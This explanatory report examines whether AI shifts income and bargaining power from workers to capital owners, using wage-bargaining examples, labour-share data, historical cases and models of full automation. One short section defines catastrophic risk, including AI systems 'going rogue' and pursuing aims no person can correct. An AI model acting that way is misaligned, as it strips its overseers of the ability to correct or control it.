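# AI, workers and owners: the dispute over economic power and its relation to catastrophic risk

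## What the dispute is about

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming paid workers 53.0 percent of the value of their output in wages and benefits. That was the lowest share since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Meanwhile, companies are building data centres to run AI systems. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, expects this construction to rank among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history.

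Many critics of AI argue that it mainly serves to shift income and bargaining power from workers to the owners of capital, which this report calls the owner-class critique. Others think the gravest danger is a catastrophe in which AI kills people on a huge scale or humans lose control of it. A person can hold both views, and much of the dispute is about how they fit together.

Workers' share of national income has been falling since the 1980s, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, so the low share is not itself evidence that AI is to blame. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal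 Reserve staff paper, and describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. The owner-class critique is therefore mostly a forecast, and judging it requires knowing how a machine could change what an employer must pay.

### How output divides between labour and capital

A car factory buys steel and parts and sells cars. The difference between what it spends on those inputs and what it earns from the cars is the factory's own output, and somebody receives every dollar of it. Part goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest or rent. Capital here means everything productive that someone can own, such as machines, buildings, software, data centres and AI models. The labour share is the fraction of income or output that goes to workers as wages and benefits. If the factory's own output is worth $100 million and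 it spends $60 million on its workers, its labour share is 60 percent. (Published series count income and output differently, so figures from two of them seldom match.)

Forty years ago, according to Axios, scores of workers in a car factory attached parts by hand. Robots now do most of that work, and more of the money from each car goes to the shareholders who own the robots. The critics expect AI to have the same effect on office work.

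Workers and owners overlap. A nurse with a pension fund owns small pieces of many companies, and many executives draw a salary. But ownership is very uneven. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59 percent, according to the Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. A dollar that moves from wages to profits therefore tends to go to a richer household. The gains from the AI boom have also gone to few companies. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT.

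### Bargaining power and the outside option

Bargaining power is how far one side can move the terms of a deal in its favour. It depends on what each side would lose without a deal. *The importance of options outside of the game*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, defines an outside option as the payoff a player gets without taking part in the interaction. For a worker, that is the best she can get by leaving her employer.

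Suppose a worker adds $40 an hour to her employer's revenue and could earn $20 an hour at her next-best job. She will not work for less than $20, and the employer will not pay more than $40. Any wage in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $20 gap is the surplus, and if they split it evenly, she earns $30 an hour.

Now a machine comes on the market that can do the same job for $28 an hour. The employer will no longer pay her more than that, because the machine would be cheaper. Any deal must now fall between $20 and $28, and an even split gives her $24. She has lost a fifth of her pay, although she works as well as before and the employer never bought the machine. Her wage also no longer rises with her productivity. If she added $50 an hour instead of $40, the employer would still refuse to pay more than $28.

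Two further changes would make things worse for her. Other employers can buy the machine too, so her next-best offer may fall. If it fell to $14, an even split would give her $21. If instead the machine's price dropped to $18 while her next-best job still paid $20, the employer would not pay her more than $18 and she would not accept less than $20, so the employer would use the machine.

A cheap tool that is useless without her but lets her add $60 an hour has the opposite effect. The employer would now pay up to $60, and the even split gives her $40. AI's effect on pay therefore depends heavily on whether it does the job without a person or helps a person do it.

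The even split is an assumption, and some workers get much less than half. In CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, a company offers a worker barely more than he could get by leaving town. When he could get 50 elsewhere, he gets 51 of a total of 220 and the company gets 169. When life elsewhere improves and he could get 80, he gets 81 of the same total and the company gets 139. A worker in his position has almost no share of the surplus for a machine to reduce. AI would hurt him by making his alternatives worse or by replacing him.

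A worker's outside option also depends on how long it takes to find another job, since leaving one usually means some time out of work. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees* gives the example of Maria, who earns $12 an hour, or $10 after allowing for the effort of working. If she lost her job, she would spend 44 weeks unemployed, which is worth $6 an hour to her, and then find work worth $9 an hour. Her average over three years would be $8.15 an hour, so her present job is worth $1.85 an hour more to her than leaving. If finding work took twice as long, the average would drop to about $7.31, and her position would be weaker even if every employer in town paid the same as before.

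The number of employers matters for the same reason. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example where people remain better than AI at individual tasks but AI becomes better at coordination. Adding people to a firm improves its skills but worsens its coordination, and poor coordination does more harm in larger firms. Past a threshold, AI firms can grow large enough to undercut the small firms that employ people. Those firms close, and human wages fall to the outside option. Even a small employer can keep wages above that level, so its closure can lower pay by more than its share of output would suggest. The example shows that this can happen under chosen assumptions, but it doesn't show how likely it is. An employer has what economists call monopsony power when it can underpay workers because few would leave. Whether AI has increased this power is an empirical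 question.

### Four claims that people often run together

People who say AI will hurt workers may mean that people will lose their jobs, wages will fall, the labour share will fall, or workers will lose power. Each can happen without the others. The table starts from an imaginary economy of 100 workers and changes one thing at a time. The last column shows what a worker would give up by leaving her employer, which is a rough gauge of bargaining power if the employer's alternatives are held fixed.

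| Case | People in work | Pay per worker | Total output | Labour share | Loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 10,000 | 60% | 10 |
| Jobs disappear | 80 | 75 | 10,000 | 60% | 10 |
| Wages fall | 100 | 54 | 9,000 | 60% | 10 |
| The labour share falls | 100 | 66 | 12,000 | 55% | 10 |
| Workers lose power | 100 | 60 | 10,000 | 60% | 30 |

In the second row, 20 of the 100 workers lose their jobs to machines. Employers badly need the skills of the other 80, whose pay rises enough to keep the total wage bill at 6,000. In the third row, an energy shortage cuts output by a tenth. Everyone keeps their job, but workers' pay and owners' income both fall by a tenth.

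The fourth row most resembles the recent American experience. Output grows by 20 percent and pay by 10 percent, so workers are better off but have a smaller share. When the US labour share reached its record low, real hourly compensation, which is pay and benefits after inflation, was 1.0 percent higher than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. Defenders of the investment boom stress that workers can be better off with a smaller share of a larger economy. Axios notes in support that median household income, after inflation, was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984. But a household's income also rises when a second member takes a job or when the household owns shares, so the figure does not by itself show that an hour of work pays better.

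In the last row, jobs, pay and output are unchanged, but rival employers have bought machines and stopped hiring. A worker who would once have lost 10 by leaving would now lose 30, though her existing contract protects her pay until the next negotiation. The usual data do not show this change, so neither critics nor their opponents can use them to settle whether it has happened.

The confusion is common even in careful reporting. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* describes the labour share as a barometer of who has the upper hand between labour and capital, but it is a poor one because it can fall when workers have lost no power. In the earlier example of the helpful tool, the surplus was split evenly both times and the worker's wage rose from $30 to $40, yet her share of what she added fell from 75 to 67 percent.

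Owners do not necessarily gain when workers lose. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers and so reduce the spending they all depend on. If ten equal firms share a market, a firm that automates bears a tenth of the lost demand, and the other nine bear the rest. Each firm therefore has reason to automate, but all the owners can end up with lower profits. Bargaining between a firm and its own workers cannot fix this, since most of the damage falls on other firms. If the model is right, it is incomplete to describe automation as a simple transfer from workers to owners.

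### What "catastrophic risk" means

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that no person or institution can correct. The economic harms above fall on workers, while whoever owns the software that replaces them collects the profit. Loss of control would endanger the owners too. Mainstream economists also take this possibility seriously. *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) reports Furman's view that being first in AI will matter only in some areas, while the risk of systems "going rogue" will be a shared problem. Both camps also have reason to fear an intermediate case, in which AI remains perfectly obedient to a few people who use it to rule everyone else.

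### Who holds which view

Labour-oriented critics start with who owns AI. The Nobel-winning economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that when money dominates politics, policy favours people who already have power. He fears a society in which AI enriches the owners of platforms and strips opportunity from the middle class, which Fortune sums up as "an oligarchy with better technology". Stiglitz does not oppose the technology itself, and uses it for his own research, comparing it to a team of fast assistants.

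Some economists take the bargaining example to its limit by studying full automation, a hypothetical state in which machines can do all economically valuable work as well and as cheaply as people. The price of the machine then caps the wage in every job, so the pay a worker could get elsewhere falls along with her current pay. Economists who share none of the critics' politics can therefore still conclude that nearly all income would go to owners.

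Other economists doubt that AI weakens workers. They expect many tasks to remain for people and new ones to appear. Barr, who takes neither side, illustrates their scenario with spreadsheets, which replaced the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. The record so far fits their view better than the critics'. Barr said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), though he also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

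Researchers of catastrophic risk mostly worry about harms that nobody could undo, such as extinction, whereas a later government can still tax profits and raise wages. Many of these researchers could accept everything the labour-oriented critics say about wages and still give priority to catastrophic risk.

The economists in these groups disagree mainly about whether people will keep work that machines cannot do more cheaply. They also disagree about competition. Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that any small business can use, and another in which a few firms dominate and most of the returns go to their owners. There is also disagreement about whether a fall in workers' share of income is a harm in itself if their pay keeps rising, which is a question of values that no data will settle.

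The largest questions concern both economics and catastrophic risk. One is whether workers would keep a say in how the country is run if machines made their labour unnecessary, since workers can now strike and governments need the taxes they pay. Some people suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from workers, and others reply that an economy run by machines is one of the ways humans might lose control. People also disagree about remedies. A tax on profits could compensate workers but would leave an uncontrollable AI system just as dangerous, whereas slowing the replacement of people by machines might help workers and reduce that danger.

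## The critique: AI serves the people who own it

Stated at its strongest, the owner-class critique needs no malfunctioning AI and no villains. It has five premises:

1. Companies build and buy AI mainly to spend less on labour.
2. A few companies and investors own most of it.
3. Workers whom a machine could replace lose bargaining power, even if they keep their jobs.
4. Owners turn some of their gains into political influence and use it to protect the rest.
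5. All this happens when AI works as intended, so fixing its faults would not help.

If all five hold, income and power keep moving towards owners as AI improves. Voters would struggle to reverse the shift, because the owners would also have gained influence over the government.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who sell or finance AI. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, cites a Wall Street Journal article in which backers of the investment boom argue that replacing a large share of office workers would save more than enough to repay the money. Investors also reward companies that act on this idea. Matthew Butterick's essay *Extinction-level capitalism* reports that one technology company's shares rose by nearly 25 percent when it dismissed 40 percent of its staff in early 2026 and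 credited AI.

Mateescu and colleagues report that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies are technology companies that have invested in AI. Competition within this small group could still pass much of the gain from AI to customers. Mateescu and colleagues also report that technology companies are forming super PACs, which are political spending committees, to defeat legislators who want stricter AI rules. This shows that the companies are seeking influence, though they may not succeed.

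The argument depends mostly on the claim about bargaining power. As the earlier wage example showed, a cheap machine can lower a worker's pay even if her employer never buys it. If replaceable workers could keep their bargaining power, concentrated ownership would matter much less.

### From Marx to the tomato harvester

The argument is much older than AI. In the early nineteenth century the Luddites, English textile workers whose trades were disappearing, smashed the new machines. Marx thought they had picked the wrong target. He wrote in *Capital Volume One* that it took time before workers learned to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". A machine by itself shortens a task, but an owner who wants the most from it may use it to make people work longer.

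Marx also described machines as weapons in disputes over pay. He quoted Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who brought in self-acting machine tools after the long engineers' strikes of 1851. A boy could supervise them. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

Many economists of the time replied that a machine frees the money that used to pay wages, and that this money employs the same people elsewhere. Marx answered with the example of a carpet factory. The owner employs 100 people at £30 a year each and spends another £3,000 on raw material. He dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine. His total outlay is still £6,000, but wages have dropped from half of it to a quarter, and he has nothing left to rehire anyone. Even if the machine cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would rehire 16 people at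 most. Building the machine creates some work for mechanics, but less than the carpet makers lost, because the machine's price also covers materials and the builder's profit.

Marx accepted that machines could create jobs in other industries, so he did not conclude that total employment must fall. If power looms turn out four times as much cloth, for example, somebody has to produce four times as much raw material. But he argued that displaced workers are worth little outside their old trade, so they crowd into whatever work they can get and push down wages there. In modern terms, this worsens the outside option even of people who never worked with machines.

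The political theorist Langdon Winner put more weight on the technology itself. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he found "an obvious wisdom" in the maxim that the social or economic system around a technology matters and the technology does not, but he also argued that some technologies favour particular arrangements of power. Nuclear weapons practically require a strict chain of command. Other technologies don't require any one arrangement but fit some much better than others.

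Winner's best-known example, which Butterick retells, is a mechanical tomato harvester from the University of California, Davis. The machine was so productive that growers without it could not compete, and so expensive that only growers with plenty of capital could buy it. As a result, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and around 32,000 jobs disappeared.

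The figures compare two dates, so other changes in farming may explain part of the fall. They also combine the growers' loss of farms with the pickers' loss of work. If the small growers had bought harvesters together and shared them, more farms might have survived, but most of the pickers would still have lost their work because the machines would still have picked the tomatoes. Wider ownership could therefore have left the pickers' problem unsolved unless they had owned a share of the machines too.

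### Why workers gained from earlier machines

The obvious objection to Marx is that factory workers' descendants became far richer. In *Power and Progress*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) try to explain why. They accept that technology has made people today much better off, but they deny that the gains spread by themselves. Better ploughs and mills did almost nothing for medieval peasants, who made up close to 90 percent of the population. British textile factories made a few people very rich but, by the economists' account, did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years.

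Trade unions, competitive elections and labour laws then gave British workers more say over how employers organised production and set wages. A new wave of innovation from the United States also made workers more productive, whereas earlier machines had mostly replaced or monitored them. The two changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each helped workers.

Acemoglu and Johnson call the expected link from productivity to wages the "productivity bandwagon". The Irish Times review of their book (2023) describes the bandwagon as broken, since productivity has grown for half a century while real wages have been relatively stagnant. The two economists think AI, too, will enrich a narrow elite unless people again organise to change how companies develop and use technology.

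The history of British factories weakens any version of the critique that rests on ownership alone. Wages rose while the factories were still privately owned, because workers could organise and the factories could not run without them.

### Butterick's argument about handouts

Butterick doubts that the same escape will work again. He is a lawyer, programmer and typeface designer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, so he is not neutral. He argues that workers and industry still needed each other during their conflicts in the late nineteenth century. Workers could withhold their labour as well as vote, whereas people replaced by AI would have no labour to withhold and might depend on AI companies for basic needs.

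Several AI executives predict that their technology will make everyone rich, and Butterick reaches this conclusion even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that living standards will rise. He calls the promised benefits "goodies" and asks who would hand them out. Governments could tax AI companies and spend the money. Prices could drop so far that everyone could afford more, though he expects this to happen sooner for streaming films than for food or healthcare. He thinks it most likely that the companies would provide the benefits directly, as employers did in the company towns of the late nineteenth century.

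If private companies provided benefits directly, recipients would lose some legal protection. An American who insults the government still gets her unemployment cheque, because the First Amendment protects her speech. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a company that supported her could write its own conditions into a contract and cut her off for criticising it. Even if no company did so, people who relied on one for healthcare would have reason to take its side in a dispute with the government. Generous benefits could therefore weaken democracy, because the larger they were, the more reluctant people would be to risk losing them.

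Butterick's argument is weakest on taxation, which he dismisses too quickly. He calls it inconceivable that American AI companies would consent to high taxes, but governments can normally tax a company without its consent. His argument works only if the companies already have enough influence to block the tax, which is the critique's fourth premise. The handouts could deepen political capture, but they don't explain how it starts.

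Butterick's own comparison with oil states also suggests that the outcome depends on who controls the money. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens housing, healthcare and public jobs while collecting little tax, but they allow no democratic participation and, as he acknowledges, were never liberal democracies. Norway put its surplus oil revenue into a public fund now worth more than $2 trillion, and it remains a robust democracy. Butterick objects that the wealth has loosened Norway's financial discipline and contributed to high dropout and unemployment rates. Those are real problems, but they are much less serious than the loss of political independence he fears. His stronger point is that Norway had 50 years of careful preparation.

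### Harm from AI that does not work

Mateescu and colleagues agree with Butterick about who is likely to lose, but they doubt that AI is as useful as its sellers claim. They think most companies have struggled to find good uses for the latest tools, and that the efficiency gains "remain to be proven". They also think companies such as Salesforce, Amazon and Walmart have used AI as an excuse to lay off tens of thousands of people. On this account, workers can lose even if the critique's fifth premise is false and AI does not work as intended.

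In the 2010s many universities cut staff on the promise that massive open online courses would replace professors. The courses faded in popularity, but the jobs never returned, as the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom has observed. Mateescu and colleagues see a similar pattern where governments have cut public services and AI companies then offer to fill the gap.

The primer also argues that employers can use AI to lower the value of workers' expertise even when the AI can't match it. The Washington Post said it would hire more nonprofessional writers and have an AI editor coach them, and a few months later it laid off large numbers of professional staff. That sequence doesn't prove that one caused the other. The primer draws on published research, press reports and mid-2025 interviews with 21 experts, many of them close to workers' organisations. It is therefore a good guide to what those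 organisations fear, but a poor one to how often it happens.

### Three versions of the critique

Critics who sound alike can therefore be making different claims.

| Version | Source of the harm | Does AI have to work well? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inherently favours owners | A technology that replaces labour and takes huge sums to build | Yes | Workers gain pay and leverage from AI under ordinary private ownership |
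| AI favours owners under present ownership | The people who now own AI and decide how to use it | Yes | Workers do just as badly where they share ownership or control |
| Talk of AI disciplines workers | Threats of replacement, and layoffs that employers blame on AI | No | Threats of replacement leave workers' pay demands unchanged |

Butterick comes closest to the inherent version, since he says AI's principal function is to concentrate capital. The New Republic takes the ownership view. It compares blaming AI for its side effects with blaming cars for road accidents, and proposes that displaced workers own the machines that replaced them. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman imagines AI arriving in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and antitrust policy was robust. He thinks its destructive effects would very likely have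 been limited.

A comparison of two existing tools also supports the view that control matters more than the technology. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare an assistant that talks cleaners through unfamiliar jobs, such as removing a stubborn grease stain, with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the main difference is what each employer wants from it. But they cannot say which design will prevail, and they suggest employers may find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant to control workers. If competition pushed every employer to do this, the inherent version of the critique would be right in practice.

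In the wage example, an employer could lower pay through talk alone. If the employer persuades the worker that a $28 machine can do her job, she settles for $24 an hour instead of $30, even if no such machine exists. She would do better to refuse, because an employer who is bluffing still gains by paying her $30. Every layoff that another company blames on AI makes the bluff easier to believe. Whether employers have gained this kind of power, including through monitoring, is a separate empirical question.

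### Buyers may want AI that assists workers

The critique's first premise is open to challenge because the companies that buy AI are not the ones that build it. Butterick replies that customers will pay less for a tool that assists workers than for one that replaces them, but this is not always true. A tool that helps an employee bring in an extra $80,000 of profit is worth as much to the company as one that saves her $80,000 salary. The value of assisting workers depends on whether the company can sell more. A law firm that turns clients away could use the extra capacity, but a payroll department has a fixed number of payslips to produce and can save money only by cutting staff.

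AI's unreliability gives its buyers another reason to keep human workers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a machine working alone has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant only has to improve on what the expert could do without it, as a stethoscope does for a doctor. Schneider Electric built an AI assistant that suggests repairs to electricians and engineers and drafts their maintenance reports. It reportedly halved the time a report takes, but there are no data on its effect on wages. By June 2024 almost 80 percent of American patent examiners had used AI search tools.

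An AI tool that assists workers can still lower their pay if it makes their training unnecessary. Aircraft mechanics need federal certification and earn a median of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two tools for them, either of which a seller could truthfully describe as helping workers. The first would let anyone with basic manual skills do the job by following instructions from a headset. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for certified skill, and mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose rare faults. This would make their expertise more valuable, although senior mechanics may face more competition from juniors who learn faster.

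The three economists think the market underinvests in tools that make expertise more valuable. They blame financial incentives and a belief in the AI field that the highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. They admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. The first premise is therefore reasonable as a description of what leading AI developers aim for, but not as a rule about what every buyer wants.

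### Workers and owners are not uniform classes

The same technology can help some workers and hurt others, so workers as a class may not share one interest in it. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, as ride-hailing apps made knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings fell over the same period from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Established drivers lost out, while many newcomers took the work because it was better than their alternatives.

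Owners differ even more. Butterick warns that a company that replaces its experts with AI makes its product easy to copy, because competitors can buy the same AI. Prices fall, and the company may end up worth less. AI suppliers could also use such customers to learn which businesses are profitable and then enter those markets. Many owners of capital would then lose out, like the small tomato growers.

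Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, agrees that a model with only workers and capitalists is "much too simplistic". Almost everyone with a pension owns some capital, but he argues that because ownership is so unequal, a falling labour share does more damage than it would if all capitalists were alike. It widens the gap between workers and owners, and it also increases the financial and political dominance of a very small group of extremely wealthy people. On his account, the critique should be about income moving to that group from most people, including many modest owners.

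Krugman expects wages to grow more slowly and thinks they could conceivably fall, but he does not expect mass unemployment. He argues that spending on data centres is "crowding out" investment that would employ more people, a reason that has little to do with AI doing people's jobs.

Krugman explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that AI investment crowds out other investment by raising interest rates. When an economy is close to full employment, borrowers already use nearly all the available credit. AI companies that want to borrow hundreds of billions more push interest rates up, and people drop plans to build houses or factories. The AI companies are less sensitive to higher rates because much of their money goes on chips that lose value within a few years anyway. This would not happen in a depressed economy with idle workers and savings. Nor did it happen in the technology boom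 of the 1990s, when large inflows of foreign money let other investment rise too. Krugman finds no sign of such inflows now.

*Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026) compares employment at AI data centres with the employment that the same investment would support elsewhere. A typical large campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The American economy has about $700,000 of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, for each worker. At that ratio, $8.2 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 11,000 jobs, roughly a hundred times as many. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest data-centre companies will spend over $10 trillion through 2032, and estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He means that employers would compete less for workers, so wages would be lower than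 otherwise, not that ten million people would be out of work.

The mechanism is plausible, but the ten million figure is very rough. It relies on an average, and a dollar put into a restaurant employs far more people than a dollar put into an apartment block, which needs few workers once it is finished. Krugman thinks housing is one of the main things data centres are displacing. Chips also wear out quickly, so much of the $10 trillion would replace earlier purchases rather than add to the stock of capital. His main evidence is that other investment has fallen as a share of the economy since early 2023 while technology investment rose, which could have more than one cause.

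In June 2026 Krugman doubted that AI would greatly harm workers, but he says the scale of the spending helped change his mind. If he is right about crowding out, workers could lose bargaining power even if AI can never do their jobs.

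## The economic case that full automation would leave income to owners

Krugman's argument about data centres assumes an economy that still needs workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would receive the income in an economy that no longer needed workers. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs, unless governments around the world taxed capital heavily.

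Trammell and Patel count an economy as fully automated even if machines make only a close substitute for some goods, provided that machines are plentiful. Some people might still work in such an economy, even for high wages. They don't predict when full automation will happen.

### Why accumulating capital used to help workers

They start from an argument the French economist Thomas Piketty made in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that without strong redistribution, inequality keeps growing until war interrupts it or heirs squander their fortunes. Rich people save more of their income than poor people do. They also earn higher returns, because they can hire better advisers and reach more investments. A growing share of capital therefore ends up with people who are already rich.

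That alone need not make incomes much more unequal. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and this barely affects inequality because carrots account for so little of national income. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in developed countries. Piketty's argument requires that share to rise as the rich accumulate more capital, and he thought it did.

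Trammell and Patel, like most economists, think he was wrong about this. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When owners accumulate more hammers than workers can use, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. The same would happen to a small group who owned all the oases in a desert. One owner could earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all kept digging until water was plentiful, its price would fall so far that their combined income would drop, and everyone who uses the water would benefit.

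Several facts fit this account. The division of income between workers and owners was roughly constant for centuries, which would be an odd coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. Among the most advanced economies, owners tend to receive a smaller share of income where there is more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that firms were short of it. Growth has also been fairly steady, whereas new technology should have made it accelerate if machines could already multiply usefully without workers. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

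Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. Under the hammer argument, the owners' share of income should have risen at that time, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily then, and that the pattern may disappear if one leaves out housing and allows for depreciation. The Richmond Fed describes research that supports Piketty, in which capital replaced labour easily and the labour share fell most where investment goods had become cheapest relative to other goods. However, it says that only a minority of economists hold this view.

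### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht gives the example of wages that rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2, and the owners' share of income grows because the amount of equipment per worker has risen by more than equipment's relative price has fallen. If firms use only 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the owners' share shrinks. At an elasticity of 1, the shares stay the same.

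A standard formula shows what this does to pay:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, as in a competitive market, capital's share of income is aK^r divided by the expression in square brackets.

Suppose a is 0.4 and there is one unit of labour. The table shows what happens as capital grows from 1 to 10 and then to 100.

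| Capital | Elasticity | Output | Capital's share | Owners' total income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 1.00 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 6% | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.48 | 68% | 2.36 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 21.16 | 87% | 18.40 | 2.76 |

When capital grows tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, owners earn a quarter of what they did before. With an elasticity of 2, their share of income rises from 40 to 68 percent, but the wage also nearly doubles. Workers can therefore lose most of their share of income while their pay rises. When capital reaches 100, workers earn more in the economy where machines replace them easily, because that economy has grown so much larger.

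In the formula, labour is a bottleneck if the elasticity is 0.5, because output is zero without workers, however much capital there is. If the elasticity is 2, ten units of capital produce 1.6 units of output with no workers. Trammell and Patel think labour has been a bottleneck until now and that advanced AI and robotics will remove this bottleneck.

There is little sign of this yet. If machines could build machines without people, nearly every dollar spent on electronics would go to owners of capital at some stage of the supply chain. Trammell puts the current share at around half. In July 2026, *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project he works on, classed that share as flat or slightly falling. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect "weak links", the tasks that still need people, to hold back growth from automation. The premise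 of full automation is a forecast about machines that do not yet exist, and past data cannot confirm it.

Acemoglu and his co-authors hope that developers can instead build tools that make workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel doubt this could protect the labour share for ever. If workers kept a fixed share of a growing economy, their wages would rise without limit, and sooner or later it would be profitable to build machines that could do the work of even the hardest workers to replace.

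### What the formula leaves out

The wage rises in the example partly because there are only two inputs. In practice, AI and workers both need buildings and machinery. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes this capital separately. In that model, more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only once the elasticity exceeds about 3.

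To see why, suppose other capital earns a third of all income and stays fixed while AI grows tenfold, with the same weights as before for AI and labour. If the elasticity is 2, the wage rises by about 23 percent. If it is 5, the wage falls by about 17 percent, because AI does nearly the same work as people and leaves each of them with less equipment. The wage would fall less, or might not fall at all, if owners also built more equipment.

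The formula also holds the parameter *a* fixed, whereas automation moves tasks from people to machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) examines an economy in which machines gradually take over every task as data accumulates. Capital's share in that economy can approach 100 percent even though the tasks complement one another. A low elasticity therefore protects workers only if they keep some important tasks.

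### Why a few owners would pull ahead of the rest

A rising capital share would matter less if everyone owned the same amount of capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same fund, covering every kind of capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share approached 100 percent.

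But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which play no part in making chips or robots. Company shares should gain far more value, and fewer people own them. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income figure could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

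Differences in saving would increase inequality further. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and earn 10 percent a year. The first spends half its income and the second spends a fifth. After 50 years the first has about $11 million and the second has about $47 million, and the gap keeps widening. Until now, capital accumulation has tended to lower returns and raise wages, which has let other families catch up. Under full automation that would stop, and a family that had spent its fortune could not earn it back by working.

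The rich may also keep earning higher returns. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their founders, employees and large investors can buy a direct stake. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to technology and other intangible assets, which outsiders struggle to value. New founders displace some old fortunes today, but this would end if AI systems founded the companies and the existing rich owned the AI.

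The claim that private markets would widen the wealth gap is one of the weaker parts of the argument. Ordinary investors can own private companies indirectly through public ones, and AI may make companies easier to value. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell himself guessed that investing in the whole economy would get easier in the long run. Unequal saving would still widen the gap even if private markets did not contribute.

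It is also unclear which owners would gain most. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that AI software needs computers and robots to run on. They expect this physical capital to grow more slowly than the software, so its share of income would rise towards 100 percent. The company that develops the best model might then earn less than the owners of the chips.

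### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years the poorest countries have grown faster, on average, than the richest. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that poor countries have many people working without modern equipment, so imported machines and methods raise output quickly. If machines no longer needed workers, investors would have little reason to send machines to countries with plenty of labour. Each country's income would depend mostly on the capital it already owned. Oil or minerals would help only some countries, since natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the developing world's resources.

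Rich countries that import AI could also fall behind. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the United Kingdom that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. Even when the fees stay at about an eighth of output, foreigners come to own about 70 percent of the country's capital, because they save part of what they receive and use it to buy more of that capital. The 70 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions.

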